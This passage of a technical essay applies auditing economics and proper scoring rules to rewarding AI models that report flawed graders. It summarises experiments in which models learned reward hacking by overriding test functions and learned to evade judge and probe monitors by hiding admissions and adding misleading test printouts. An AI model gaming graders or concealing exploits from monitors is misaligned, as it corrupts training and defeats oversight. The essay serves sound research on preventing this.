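Many reports about graders are duplicates. In the earlier example, 300 flawed graders drew eight reports each, and checking a quarter of the reports separately takes 600 checks. If all eight reports on a grader describe the same flaw, the developer can check a quarter of the graders and apply each verdict to all eight reports, which takes 75 checks. Checking every reported grader once would take 300 checks and lower the smallest workable bonus on the hard task from 4.54 to 1.14.

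The duplicate reports don't need a new check, but they still need a verdict, because training rewards an AI model for a report whether or not the report changes anything. In Erlanson and Kleiner's model, by contrast, people care only about the decision. The developer must also make sure the reports describe the same flaw. Otherwise a spurious report could earn the bonus because another attempt had found a real flaw.

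Erlanson and Kleiner also consider a check that detects a lie with probability p and otherwise confirms whatever the person claimed. Three things change:

- the effective cost of a check rises from c to c/p;
- the organiser must sometimes check claims that don't affect the decision;
- the organiser may have to limit how much weight any claim can have.

The limit exists because a strong enough claim would be worth faking even if the organiser always checked it. By the same reasoning, if the developer checks every report and has no penalty, the bonus can be at most h/v. On the hard task this limit is 0.25, far less than the reward from an exploit. The organiser's check never rejects a true claim, so it leaves out the mistaken rejections that make penalties risky for truthful models.

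Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) reach a similar limit from a different assumption. In their model, as described by Erlanson and Kleiner, the owner always learns the truth, but only after giving away the prize, and can impose only a limited penalty. As a result, even the people with the strongest claims are only shortlisted. A developer is in a similar position if verdicts arrive after the training update. A later update could include the penalty, but it may have less effect because the model will have changed by then. Keeping the reward for unchecked reports low would be safer.

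### What the checks cost

The cost of checking reports is the number of reports times the check rate times the cost per check. If 300 of every 1,000 episodes produce a report and each check costs $5, checking every report costs $1,500 per 1,000 episodes. If the developer pays the bonus only when a check confirms the report, a workable bonus exists on the hard task only if the check rate times the penalty is at least 0.221. The lowest workable check rate is therefore 0.221/L, where L is the maximum penalty, so doubling the maximum penalty halves the lowest workable rate.

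| Largest penalty allowed | Lowest check rate | Bonus needed | Checks per 1,000 episodes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 2.56 | 133 | $664 |
| 1 | 22% | 5.13 | 66 | $332 |
| 2 | 11% | 10.26 | 33 | $166 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 25.6 | 13 | $66 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 51.3 | 7 | $33 |

These rates are minimums with no margin for error, and the bonus must grow with the penalty. If the other 700 episodes include 300 unreported high scores, silent audits of one in ten of them add 30 inspections.

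The table follows an argument that Border and Sobel trace to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and George Stigler's from 1970. If an inspector can establish the facts without error, a large enough fine deters an offence however rarely anyone inspects, so enforcement can cost almost nothing. Enforcement can also cost almost nothing in Townsend's model if punishment has no upper limit.

Border and Sobel rule out such punishments because people can't pay more than they have and the law forbids some penalties. They also limit rewards, since nobody would believe a promise of unlimited payment. In their three-level example, removing the limit on rewards would raise net revenue by only about 2%, from 1.1 towards 1.125, as the refund grew without bound and audits of the middle report became ever rarer. The lowest report would still need an audit at least half the time.

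A developer can subtract any number from a reward, but rare, large bonuses or penalties can lose much of their effect in training, for the reasons already given.

Becker's argument also assumes that offenders know the fine before anyone catches them, but a model in training responds only to the rewards its attempts have received. At a check rate of 2.2%, there is about a 33% chance that nobody checks any of the first 50 spurious reports. If the developer gives unchecked reports the full reward, training would then reinforce all 50. At a check rate of 22%, the chance that nobody checks any of them is less than one in 100,000.

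Deterring false claims can also make true ones more expensive to prove. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, study creditors who must pay to support their claims on an estate that is too small to pay everyone in full. Creditors claim the right amount only if proving a true claim costs no more than the smallest gain from it, and supporting a false claim costs at least as much as the largest gain from it. Stricter courts raise the cost of false claims but can raise the cost of true ones too. Similarly, a stricter standard of proof for reports could lower the acceptance rate for true reports as well as spurious ones.

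A cheaper check might save more than a heavier penalty. Ferraioli and Ventre point out that the same formula describes a perfect check used at random and a faulty check used every time, because each catches a lie with some probability. Suppose a judge model costs $0.10 per report and catches 30% of spurious ones, while a human costs $5 and catches them all. Running the judge on 300 reports costs $30. Sending a random 30% of them to the human catches the same share on average but costs $450.

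However, the two may not stay equivalent during training. A model can't learn which reports a random draw will select, but it may learn what kind of false report fools the judge. The judge's 30% could then fall towards zero, while the human's would stay the same. The judge may also reject true reports, which the human in this example never does.

A developer should also fix the share of reports it checks, rather than the number. With capacity for 75 checks, it can check 25% of 300 reports but only 12.5% of 600. Under payment on trust, with the amounts calculated earlier for the hard task, that drop would raise the expected reward for a spurious report from 0.05 to about 0.60. This would lead to more spurious reports, which would lower the check rate further.

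### When honest reports make checks look wasteful

If a scheme works, nearly every report is true, and a reviewer may conclude that the checks are a waste of money. Border and Sobel describe the same problem in tax collection, where the collector knows in advance that an audit will confirm the report and may then have to pay the taxpayer a refund. Audits deter lying only if the collector keeps doing them anyway. Economists call the ability to stick to such a plan *commitment*.

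An *inspection game* shows what happens without it. Suppose 30% of graders are flawed and checks are perfect. The model earns 1.1 for a report, or loses 1 if a check rejects it, and earns 0.2 for honest work under a sound grader. For the developer, a check costs 1 and accepting a spurious report costs 10. Each cell below gives the model's reward on a sound grader, followed by the developer's average cost per episode.

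| | Developer checks every report | Developer accepts every report |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports only flawed graders | 0.2; cost 0.3 | 0.2; cost 0 |
| Model reports every grader | −1; cost 1 | 1.1; cost 7 |

No combination of the model's and the developer's choices is stable. If the model reports honestly, the developer saves money by not checking. Without checks, the model gains by reporting every grader as broken. Checking then becomes worthwhile for the developer, and once reports are checked, the model does better by being honest again.

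In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize and neither can gain by changing. The model is indifferent between falsely reporting a sound grader and not reporting it when 1.1 − 2.1q = 0.2, so the check rate q is 43%. The developer is indifferent between checking a report and not checking it when 0.3 + 0.7y = 7y, where y is the share of sound graders the model falsely reports, so y is 4.8%. About one report in ten is then false.

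Raising the penalty to 5 would lower the check rate to 15% but leave the share of spurious reports unchanged, because that share depends only on the developer's costs. Cheaper checks would reduce the share. If a check cost 0.1 instead of 1, the model would falsely report about 0.4% of sound graders.

A developer who can commit to a fixed check rate does better. At a rate of 45%, a spurious report is worth 0.155 to the model, less than the 0.2 for honest work, so the model has no reason to file one. The average cost per episode is 0.135, compared with 0.33 in the equilibrium without commitment.

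The training code can provide this commitment. It can select each report for a check with a fixed probability, regardless of how many recent reports were true, and withhold the reward for a selected report until the check is complete. The brigands in Border and Sobel's example have to convince the villagers that they will keep their word, and might do so by swearing by a vengeful god or setting up a bureaucracy. A developer doesn't have to convince the model, because training at the fixed rate shapes the model's behaviour directly.

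Engineers can still change the code. Suppose they see almost no spurious reports and cut the check rate from 45% to 10%. The cut may look safe at first, because the model still has the habits it learned under the old rate. But a spurious report is now worth 0.89, so training will reinforce any that the model happens to try. Restoring the rate to 45% might not undo the damage quickly, because honest work would then be worth only 0.045 more than a spurious report, whereas at 10% the spurious report was worth 0.69 more. The developer would probably need a rate well above 45% for a while.

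Confirming a true report of a flaw helps the developer repair the grader, whereas auditing an honest taxpayer finds nothing useful. If the repair is worth more than the check, the developer will want to check even when every report is true, and so has no commitment problem. The problem returns once the developer knows about a flaw but hasn't yet fixed it, because checking further reports of the same flaw gives it no new information.

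Another remedy is to give the decision to someone else. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government unable to commit to a tax audit policy can do as well as one that can, by handing the policy to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. An AI company could similarly put a team outside the training project in charge of the check rate, and judge that team by whether it completes the required share of checks. Judging it by the number of false reports it finds would give it a reason to stop checking once the model became honest.

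## How can silence be made to pay less than a report?

Most of the bonuses calculated so far assume that nobody audits episodes in which the model reported nothing, so an unreported exploit earns the full reward of 1. Auditing some of these episodes lowers the expected reward from an unreported exploit, which also lowers the smallest bonus that works.

When an audit catches an exploit, which happens with probability k, the developer cancels the exploit's reward and subtracts a further penalty, F. The expected payoff of silent exploitation is

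X = (1 − k) − kF

With k = 0.2 and F = 1, X is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If the developer checks a quarter of reports, upholds every true report it checks, and doesn't penalize rejected reports, the smallest workable bonus is X/q, which falls from 4 to 2.4.

| Chance of catching an exploit (k) | Extra penalty (F) | Payoff of silence (X) | Smallest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
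| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last two rows hold only if honest work earns at most 0.2 under the flawed grader, because a report must also earn more than honest work does.

A smaller bonus also gives the model less reason to report a sound grader. On the hard task from the earlier examples, where honest work earns 0.05, the check rate multiplied by the penalty for a rejected report had to be at least 0.221. That minimum falls to 0.107 when X is 0.6 and reaches zero once X drops to 0.225. If F is 1, getting X that low requires a k of about 39%.

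Audits are sometimes wrong, and the penalty F then applies to honest work. If the developer audits a quarter of silent episodes and wrongly flags one in twenty of the honest passes it audits, an F of 1 reduces the value of an honest pass from 1 to 0.975, and an F of 19 reduces it to 0.75.

### Leniency for offenders who come forward

Law enforcement has a similar problem with offences that are expensive to detect. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who commit a harmful act whenever the benefit exceeds the expected fine, which is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine. The authority then offers to let anyone who reports the act pay the expected fine for certain and avoid inspection.

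Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms pollute illegally, and that the authority inspects 10% of firms and fines offenders $50,000. A polluter's expected fine is $5,000. If the authority accepts $5,000 from any firm that reports itself, polluting costs the same as before, so the same 200 firms do it. Reporting costs them no more than staying silent, so all of them may as well report. The authority then only has to inspect 10% of the other 800 firms, which takes 80 inspections instead of 100. Kaplow and Shavell prove that self-reporting can make any scheme of random inspections cheaper in this way without changing anyone's behaviour.

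For a model, the gap between 1 and X corresponds to the expected fine. If silence is worth 0.6 on average, a model that exploits a flaw and then reports it could receive 0.6 for certain and be exempt from audits and penalties. It would do as well by reporting as by staying silent, and exploiting the flaw would be no more attractive than before. A larger reward would encourage reports but also make exploits more attractive. Whether a model that exploits a flaw and reports it should keep any of its task reward is a separate question.

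The analogy with Kaplow and Shavell's model does not extend to false reports. Innocent firms in their model never confess, because confessing costs money, so the authority never has to check a confession. When reports are paid, a false one can earn more than honest work. A payment of 0.6 for any report would be harmless on a maze that the AI model solves 60% of the time, but on the hard task it is twelve times what honest work earns. Reports can go unchecked only where X is no higher than the honest score. For the hard task, that requires a k of 47.5% if F is 1, or about 16% if F is 5.

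Kaplow and Shavell also consider offences that differ in seriousness. In that case, the authority should most often inspect people who report nothing, and should never inspect people who report the most serious offences. In training, the people who report nothing correspond to silent episodes with high scores.

In this model, all the guilty confess, so when inspectors make mistakes, everyone they punish is innocent. Likewise, if a reporting scheme worked well, most of the unreported exploits that audits appeared to find would be false alarms, so a developer would want a second opinion before applying a large F.

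How much money reporting saves depends on the method of enforcement. Police who watch a road cost the same whether or not some drivers confess, and so does a monitoring model that reads every episode. Reports save money only on inspections that the developer can skip. Confessions save the most when the police already know about a crime, because one confession ends the search for a culprit.

Flawed graders resemble that last case in one respect, because the same grader scores several attempts at a task. If the model reports in one attempt that a submission can replace `check_answer`, the developer can search the other attempts for that trick. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of reporting the flaw in each of the other seven attempts in a group. An attempt that exploits the flaw then has a 52% chance of exposure, and with F = 1 its expected payoff is slightly below zero. This assumes the attempts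 are independent and the search finishes before the update. Nobody appears to have tested this approach in an experiment.

Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why real offenders keep quiet, including that some know they are unlikely to be caught. Likewise, even if k averages 0.2, an exploit that audits never catch is still worth 1. With a bonus of 2.4 and a check rate of 25%, a report is worth only 0.6, so training would favour the undetectable exploit.

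### Inspecting the episodes that nobody reported

The simplest silent audit is a deep inspection of randomly chosen episodes. The developer picks some episodes at random from those with high scores and no report, and has a person or an expensive judge model read each one in full and run stricter tests. The value of k is the share of episodes audited multiplied by the chance that an audit catches the exploit. Auditing 25% of episodes with inspectors who catch 80% of exploits gives a k of 0.2.

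Auditing unreported high scores can add more inspections than it saves. Suppose that the hard task produces 300 reports and 300 unreported high scores. With a bonus and penalty that add up to 5.43 and no audits, the developer had to check 75 of the reports. Auditing a quarter of the unreported high scores with F = 1 reduces that to about 43, but the 75 audits bring the total to about 118 inspections. With F = 5, about 59 audits would bring X down to the honest score, and the reports would need no checks.

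Each inspection takes less work when the developer plants the flaws, because it knows in advance what to look for. Under the February 2026 proposal, a model would receive the normal bonus for reporting a planted flaw and a severe penalty for exploiting it. Some planted flaws would be in particularly difficult tasks.

Planted flaws deter the model from exploiting natural ones only if it can't tell them apart. Suppose 300 of 1,000 graders have natural flaws that nobody audits, and the developer adds 75 graders with planted flaws and catches every exploit of those. A model that finds a flaw then has a 20% chance of facing a planted one, so k is 0.2. If the model can recognise half of the planted flaws, k falls to about 0.11, and the smallest bonus needed in the example rises from 2.4 to about 3.1.

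A model can learn to treat planted flaws differently from real ones without suspecting a trap. If the planted flaws all involve the same weakness, such as an unprotected answer file, training penalises the use of answer files but not other exploits. The 2026 essay on a right of appeal raises this danger and concludes that some fully random checks must always continue. The February proposal would partly remedy it with a simple switch that can make any of a large set of secure graders insecure. In the maze task, for example, the developer could load the real `check_answer` before the submission instead of after it, without changing the task description.

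The appeal essay also suggests testing for silence directly. At a random point in an episode, the training code would make the model begin an appeal and state how likely the appeal is to succeed. A model that gives a high probability but hadn't appealed on its own would lose reward. The test can only reveal what the model is willing to say, so it would miss a flaw the model has learned to deny.

### What penalties did in training

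*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested penalties for exploits in training runs. The models couldn't file reports, so the experiment provides evidence about X but not about the bonus.

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. A program earned 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for being valid code. The problem description named the function that would evaluate the solution, `run_tests()`, and a submission could replace that function with its own, as in the maze example. They ran each condition ten times, with the problems in a different order each time, for 400 training steps per run. They counted a run as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct answers or if correct answers nearly disappeared. Without a monitor, every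 run was hacked.

The experiment used two realistic monitors, neither of which had information about the loophole. One was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and was trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a *judge*, the much larger model Qwen3-235B, which read the submission and scored it for signs of cheating. When a monitor flagged an attempt, the training code either subtracted 3 points (a *penalty*) or left the attempt out of the update (*screening*).

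For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Random errors have no pattern, so the model can't learn to exploit them.

A penalty of 3 points only cancels the reward for passing, so F is 0. Wong and colleagues calculate the expected rewards under the 90% monitor, assuming honest attempts succeed 35% of the time. The other rows below extend their calculation.

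| Monitor accuracy | Expected reward for an exploit | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

An inaccurate monitor raises the expected reward for exploiting and lowers it for honest work, because it misses some exploits and penalises some honest attempts. The two rewards are equal when the monitor is 82.5% accurate. If honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, as they did at the start of training, the monitor has to be 90% accurate for the rewards to be equal.

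In the experiment, more accurate simulated monitors led to less hacking and better programming. But in an earlier trial with three runs per condition, the model still hacked in one of the runs with a 90% accurate monitor. Under that monitor, an exploit earns 0.8 on average and a failed honest attempt earns 0.5, so training still favours the exploit on problems the model can't solve. Wong and colleagues calculated that a penalty of 4 points would lower the exploit's average reward to −0.1.

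The realistic monitors did worse. With penalties from either the probe or the judge, the model hacked in most runs. Its programming ability ended slightly below its starting level with the probe and slightly above it with the judge. Both results were far short of what the model learned when there was no loophole. The simulated 70% monitor did at least as well as both, although before training the probe was 76% accurate and the judge was 86% accurate.

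Some of this failure follows from the payoffs alone. Before training, the probe caught 51% of exploits and wrongly flagged about 10% of honest answers. If a pass counts as 1, an exploit was worth 0.49 and an honest attempt about 0.25, even at the higher success rate of 35%. The judge caught 67% of exploits and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest answers, so the two were worth nearly the same, at 0.33 and 0.32. A model could gain from exploits under either monitor without learning to hide anything.

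The size of the penalty mattered in the same way. A halved penalty did not reduce hacking at all. The formula for X would suggest this result, because a caught exploit then still earns half its reward, so X can never fall below 0.5. A doubled penalty suppressed more hacking, but when it also varied with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers, such as a function that returned its input unchanged. Those answers earned almost nothing but avoided the penalty.

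Easier problems also reduced hacking, because honest work earned more reward and an exploit could add less. When Wong and colleagues used problems that raised the initial success rate from 20% to 49%, hacking occurred in only 60% of unmonitored runs and began about 70 steps later on average.

### Why leaving exploits out is not enough

Screening, which resembles a milder penalty, failed even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues removed every exploit from the training updates, but the model still hacked in four of ten runs.

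This happened because the definition of an exploit excluded submissions that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Those submissions stayed in the update and earned full reward, so training strengthened the habit of replacing the tests, and nothing weakened it. In the earlier trial, penalties with perfect labels kept hacking near zero.

Screening also changes the effect of k. A penalty gives a caught exploit a low reward, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. With screening, a caught exploit has no effect on the model, while a missed one still makes exploits more likely. Catching more exploits therefore slows their increase but doesn't reverse it. A developer who wants silent audits to lower X needs to penalise the exploits they find.

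However, screening did less harm to honest work than penalties did. At the same monitor accuracy, the share of problems that models solved in the earlier trial was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening.

### Does punishment teach concealment?

A common objection to penalising exploits is that training can't distinguish giving up an exploit from hiding it. Both avoid the penalty, but hiding it also keeps the reward. This would be especially harmful to a reporting scheme, because k would shrink during training and the model would practise hiding exploits instead of reporting them.

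The runs with the judge support the objection. In unmonitored runs, 42% of exploits contained remarks such as an admission in a comment that the code was broken or incomplete. Under the judge's penalties, fewer than 6% did. The share of exploits with explanations after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with neatly labeled printed test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly more likely to miss exploits with these features, although it was instructed not to trust the model's explanations.

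These changes also fooled judges that were not used in the training. In three runs where the original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who audits with a different judge model would therefore still have a lower k.

The probe failed in two stages. At first, the model wrote exploits that the probe had never been good at detecting. The model's internal activations shifted only after exploits had become dominant, and this shift lowered the probe's score for the same text. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the activations shifted even though the model never adopted the exploit, so a low hacking rate doesn't guarantee that a monitor still works.

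But concealment wasn't inevitable, because it depends on the monitor making predictable mistakes. The simulated monitors made random mistakes, so the models had no pattern to learn. Screening completely stopped the shift in activations, but it didn't stop the hacking. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Models trained with the best judge, GLM 5.1, ended up solving 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B.

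Wong and colleagues then tried better designs on two other tasks. In one, the model answered patients' questions and could score by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis. In the other, it wrote biographies and could score by inventing details. The new designs used more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or screening with the probe. On the medical task, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On biographies, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%, which matches the best results but not the probe's result on biographies.

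All of these results come from one small model that answered without writing out its reasoning, so they can't show whether a larger model would conceal its plans when it writes out its reasoning. The model also had no legitimate option when it couldn't solve a problem. Rewarding reports might reduce some of the pressure to hide, but that is a conjecture.

The penalties trained the model to stop writing comments that admit the code is broken, and such comments are close to being reports. This suggests that a developer who penalises exploits should exempt those the model discloses. Otherwise, the penalty will discourage the same reports that the bonus rewards.

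Concealment also makes it risky to rely on silent audits when setting the bonus. A bonus of 2.4 is enough while k is 0.2. But if the model learns to hide half of the exploits that audits used to catch, k falls to 0.1, X rises to 0.8, and a report that earns 0.6 on average again earns less than silence. Planted flaws can reveal a drop in k if the developer keeps changing them. Until there is evidence that k holds up during training, it is safer to set the bonus as if an exploit were worth close to 1 and treat the audits as a margin of safety.

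## What should a model report when it is unsure?

The inequalities for the bonus assume that the model knows whether its grader is flawed, but often it will only suspect a flaw. When a test fails, the test may require something the task never mentioned, or the model's own code may have a bug. Let π be the probability the model assigns to the grader being flawed. The developer has to decide how high π should be before the model reports, and whether to ask for a yes-or-no report or for π itself.

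### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose the developer pays only for confirmed reports and the checks make no mistakes. A report then earns B with probability qπ, loses L with probability q(1 − π), and otherwise earns nothing. If the model would earn o by not reporting, a report pays at least as much when

q[πB − (1 − π)L] ≥ o

Solving for π gives a cut-off:

π ≥ (o/q + L) / (B + L)

With a bonus of 4, a penalty of 1, a check rate of 25% and o = 0.2, the cut-off is (0.8 + 1)/5, or 0.36. A model that is 40% sure the grader is broken does better by reporting, and one that is 30% sure does better by carrying on with the task. Increasing the penalty to 5 raises the cut-off to 0.64.

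The cut-off also depends on the task, because o does. With the original payments, it is 0.24 on the hard task, where honest work earns 0.05, and 0.68 on the maze, where honest work earns 0.6. If the model has an exploit that is sure to earn 1, it reports only when it is certain the grader is flawed, because a bonus of 4 is exactly the minimum for this check rate. Raising the bonus to 5 lowers that cut-off to 0.83. If the exploit works only when the grader is flawed, the cut-off with a bonus of 5 is 0.5, because trying the exploit is then a gamble too.

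When checks make mistakes, the model should report if the probability that a check upholds the report, v + π(s − v), is at least 0.36. If checks uphold 90% of true reports (s) and 20% of spurious ones (v), it should report once π reaches 0.23. If they uphold more than 36% of spurious reports, it should report every grader, including those it knows to be sound.

If a check costs $5 and confirming a flaw is worth $20, a report is worth checking when π is at least 0.25, so the developer should want the cut-off at 0.25. In the first example, a penalty of about 0.27 would achieve this. The same penalty would produce a different cut-off on an easier task, so a single payment rule can be right for only some of the tasks.

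### The same rule for answering or abstaining

The same problem arises in building classifiers. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, state the rule as classifying when the expected loss from doing so is below the penalty for declining, and declining when it is above.

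This rule applies to reporting once the payments are rescaled so that an error loses 1. In the first example, a true report earns 1 on average, silence earns 0.2 and a spurious report earns −0.25. Compared with a true report, a spurious one loses 1.25 and silence loses 0.8. Dividing both by 1.25 gives a loss of 1 for an error and 0.64 for silence, so the model should report when its chance of being wrong is at most 64%, which is the same as the earlier cut-off of a 0.36 chance of being right.

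Developers who train models to abstain from doubtful answers also set a confidence cut-off, sometimes unintentionally. *TIAR* (2026) points out that if a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident, however hard the questions are. The same cut-off would apply to reports if the bonus for a correct report equalled the penalty for a false one and not reporting earned nothing.

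Telling a model the rule may not be enough to make the model follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put a required confidence level in the prompts of twelve versions of small open models. At a required level of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required level from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. A reporting tool could likewise produce many reports that depend little on π, so a developer should test whether reports become rarer as the cut-off rises. Moon mostly tested models that had not been trained under the rule. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes how training can collapse when abstaining is an option.

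Chow's rule also relies on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. Suppose a model's reports of missing files are right as often as it expects, but its reports of ambiguous instructions are right only half as often as it expects. The developer could set a heavier penalty for false reports of ambiguity. But to find out which kinds of report need a heavier penalty, the developer has to know what probabilities the model assigns to them.

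### Paying for a stated probability

If a model can only report yes or no, the developer can't tell whether it is 37% or 99% sure that the grader is flawed. Suppose instead that the model reports a probability ρ that the grader is flawed, a later check establishes whether it is, and the payment depends on both ρ and the result of the check.

Some obvious payment rules encourage exaggeration. If a model reports a probability ρ that the grader is flawed, and earns ρ when it is flawed and 1 − ρ when it is sound, then a model that is 60% sure of a flaw expects to earn 0.52 by reporting 60% and 0.60 by reporting 100%. Under this rule, a model that thinks a flaw is more likely than not maximizes its expected payment by claiming to be certain.

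A payment is a *proper scoring rule* if stating the believed probability always gives the highest expected payment. It is *strictly* proper if every other statement gives less. The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write y = 1 for a flawed grader and y = 0 for a sound one. In the version that rewards accuracy, the model earns

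1 − (ρ − y)²

The expected value of the squared error is

π(1 − ρ)² + (1 − π)ρ² = (ρ − π)² + π(1 − π)

The last term doesn't contain ρ, so the model can't affect it. The term before it is zero when ρ = π and positive otherwise, which proves that the rule is strictly proper. If a model is 60% sure, stating 60% has an expected value of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for stating 70% and 0.60 for stating 100%. Exaggerating by 10 percentage points therefore lowers the expected value by only 0.01, while claiming certainty lowers it by 0.16.

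There are infinitely many proper rules, and a single construction produces them. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, give a rigorous version of a result by Leonard Savage. For a yes-or-no event, choose any convex function G, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards. G(π) will be the expected payment to an honest model with belief π. When the model states ρ, draw the tangent to the graph at ρ and pay its height at the right-hand end if the grader is flawed, or at the left-hand end if it is sound:

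- flawed: G(ρ) + (1 − ρ)G′(ρ)
- sound: G(ρ) − ρG′(ρ)

A model with belief π then expects a payment equal to the tangent's height at π. A convex graph never falls below its tangents, so no statement can earn more than G(π) in expectation, and stating π earns exactly that. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule comes from a convex function in this way. The Brier score comes from G(π) = 1 − π(1 − π).

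### A bonus with a penalty is a coarse scoring rule

In the first example, a model earns an average of 0.2 if it stays silent and 1.25π − 0.25 if it reports. A model that follows the cut-off earns the larger of the two, which is constant up to the cut-off of 0.36 and then rises linearly with π. This function is convex, so the bonus and penalty form a proper scoring rule. The rule isn't strictly proper, because all beliefs on the same side of the cut-off lead to the same choice and the same payments.

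More corners would reveal more about the model's belief. Imagine a ladder of small bets with cut-offs t spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each bet wins 1 − t if the grader is flawed and loses t if it is sound, so it is worth taking only when π is above t. Stating ρ means taking all the bets with cut-offs below ρ. With many bets, twice the average payment over the whole ladder comes to

- 1 − (1 − ρ)² if the grader is flawed
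- −ρ² if it is sound

These are the Brier payments, except that a statement about a sound grader earns 1 less. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that nearly every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of such two-choice problems, a result Gneiting and Raftery discuss. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to design rewards for language models.

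With the ladder, a developer can choose where precision matters. If they will check any report with a probability above 25%, they gain little from knowing whether the model is 80% or 90% sure. If they place more of the bets near 25%, the model loses more of its expected payment by misstating a probability in that range, and the rule remains proper.

### Why a hopeless appeal could pay

The August 2026 essay on a right of appeal proposes using a Brier score or another proper scoring rule to reward the text of each appeal, regardless of the verdict. The model therefore has no reason to exaggerate an appeal's chances. But the reward also affects which appeals the model makes, and a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good incentives for that choice.

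With the raw Brier score, an appeal that succeeds with probability π earns 1 − π(1 − π) on average if the model reports π honestly. That is 0.75 for an appeal with an even chance, 0.91 for one that is 90% likely to succeed, and 1, the maximum, for one that is certain to succeed or certain to fail. If appeals are optional, a model can therefore earn the maximum by filing a baseless appeal and stating a probability of 0.

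Leaving out the 1, which makes the score minus the squared error, doesn't help. No appeal can then earn more than zero, and the appeals the model is unsure about, which might reveal something new, lose the most. The essay says that a score could make the model reluctant to appeal, and it proposes forced appeals as one remedy.

Experiments on ordinary questions show how strong this kind of incentive can be. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small open model, to answer a question and state its confidence in the answer. Here too, the model could guarantee failure, by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating a confidence near zero. When they rewarded only the Brier score, the model's accuracy on the easiest problems in BigMath, a mathematics collection, was 0.03%, compared with 95.4% when they rewarded only correctness. Under rewards with this weakness, the model sometimes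 replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

A milder version of the flaw affected accuracy differently across datasets. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted twice the squared error in the stated confidence. In theory, giving up should score higher than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, this reward lowered accuracy on a set of reading questions with some of the source texts removed, from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. Accuracy hardly changed on BigMath but fell almost to zero on a third collection, DeepMath-103K. The formula shows when giving up would score higher, but it doesn't predict whether a model will learn to give up in a particular training run.

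### Three ways to repair the payment

One fix is to score every episode. The model must always end with a probability that its grader is flawed, so it can't pick the easy cases. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied this method to a model's confidence in its own answers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error in the stated confidence. They prove that this rewards both accuracy and honest confidence, because an honest answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on reading questions had an average gap of 0.03 between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 0.37 for one trained on correctness alone. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

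That result makes it plausible that models could learn to state accurate probabilities about graders, although judging a grader is a different skill from judging one's own answer. The gap was 0.21 on question sets outside the training material.

Scoring every episode has a weakness of its own when the statement affects other rewards. Suppose a model knows that its grader is flawed and has an exploit worth 1, and suppose the chance that an audit cancels that reward is equal to ρ. The model's total expected reward is

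(1 − ρ) + [1 − (1 − ρ)²]

A model that is certain does best by claiming an even chance (ρ = 0.5). If the Brier score is made five times as large, the model does best by claiming 0.9. Choosing the audits without looking at ρ removes the distortion, but then the developer can't use the model's claims to decide which exploits to look for.

A second repair keeps appeals optional but pays only for improvement over a base rate. If r is the usual share of flawed graders, the payment is the squared error of stating r minus the squared error of stating ρ:

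(r − y)² − (ρ − y)²

The first term depends only on the outcome. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* notes that adding such a term to a score, or multiplying the score by a positive constant, doesn't change which statement is best. An honest appeal now earns (π − r)² on average, so it pays only for information the developer couldn't get from the base rate.

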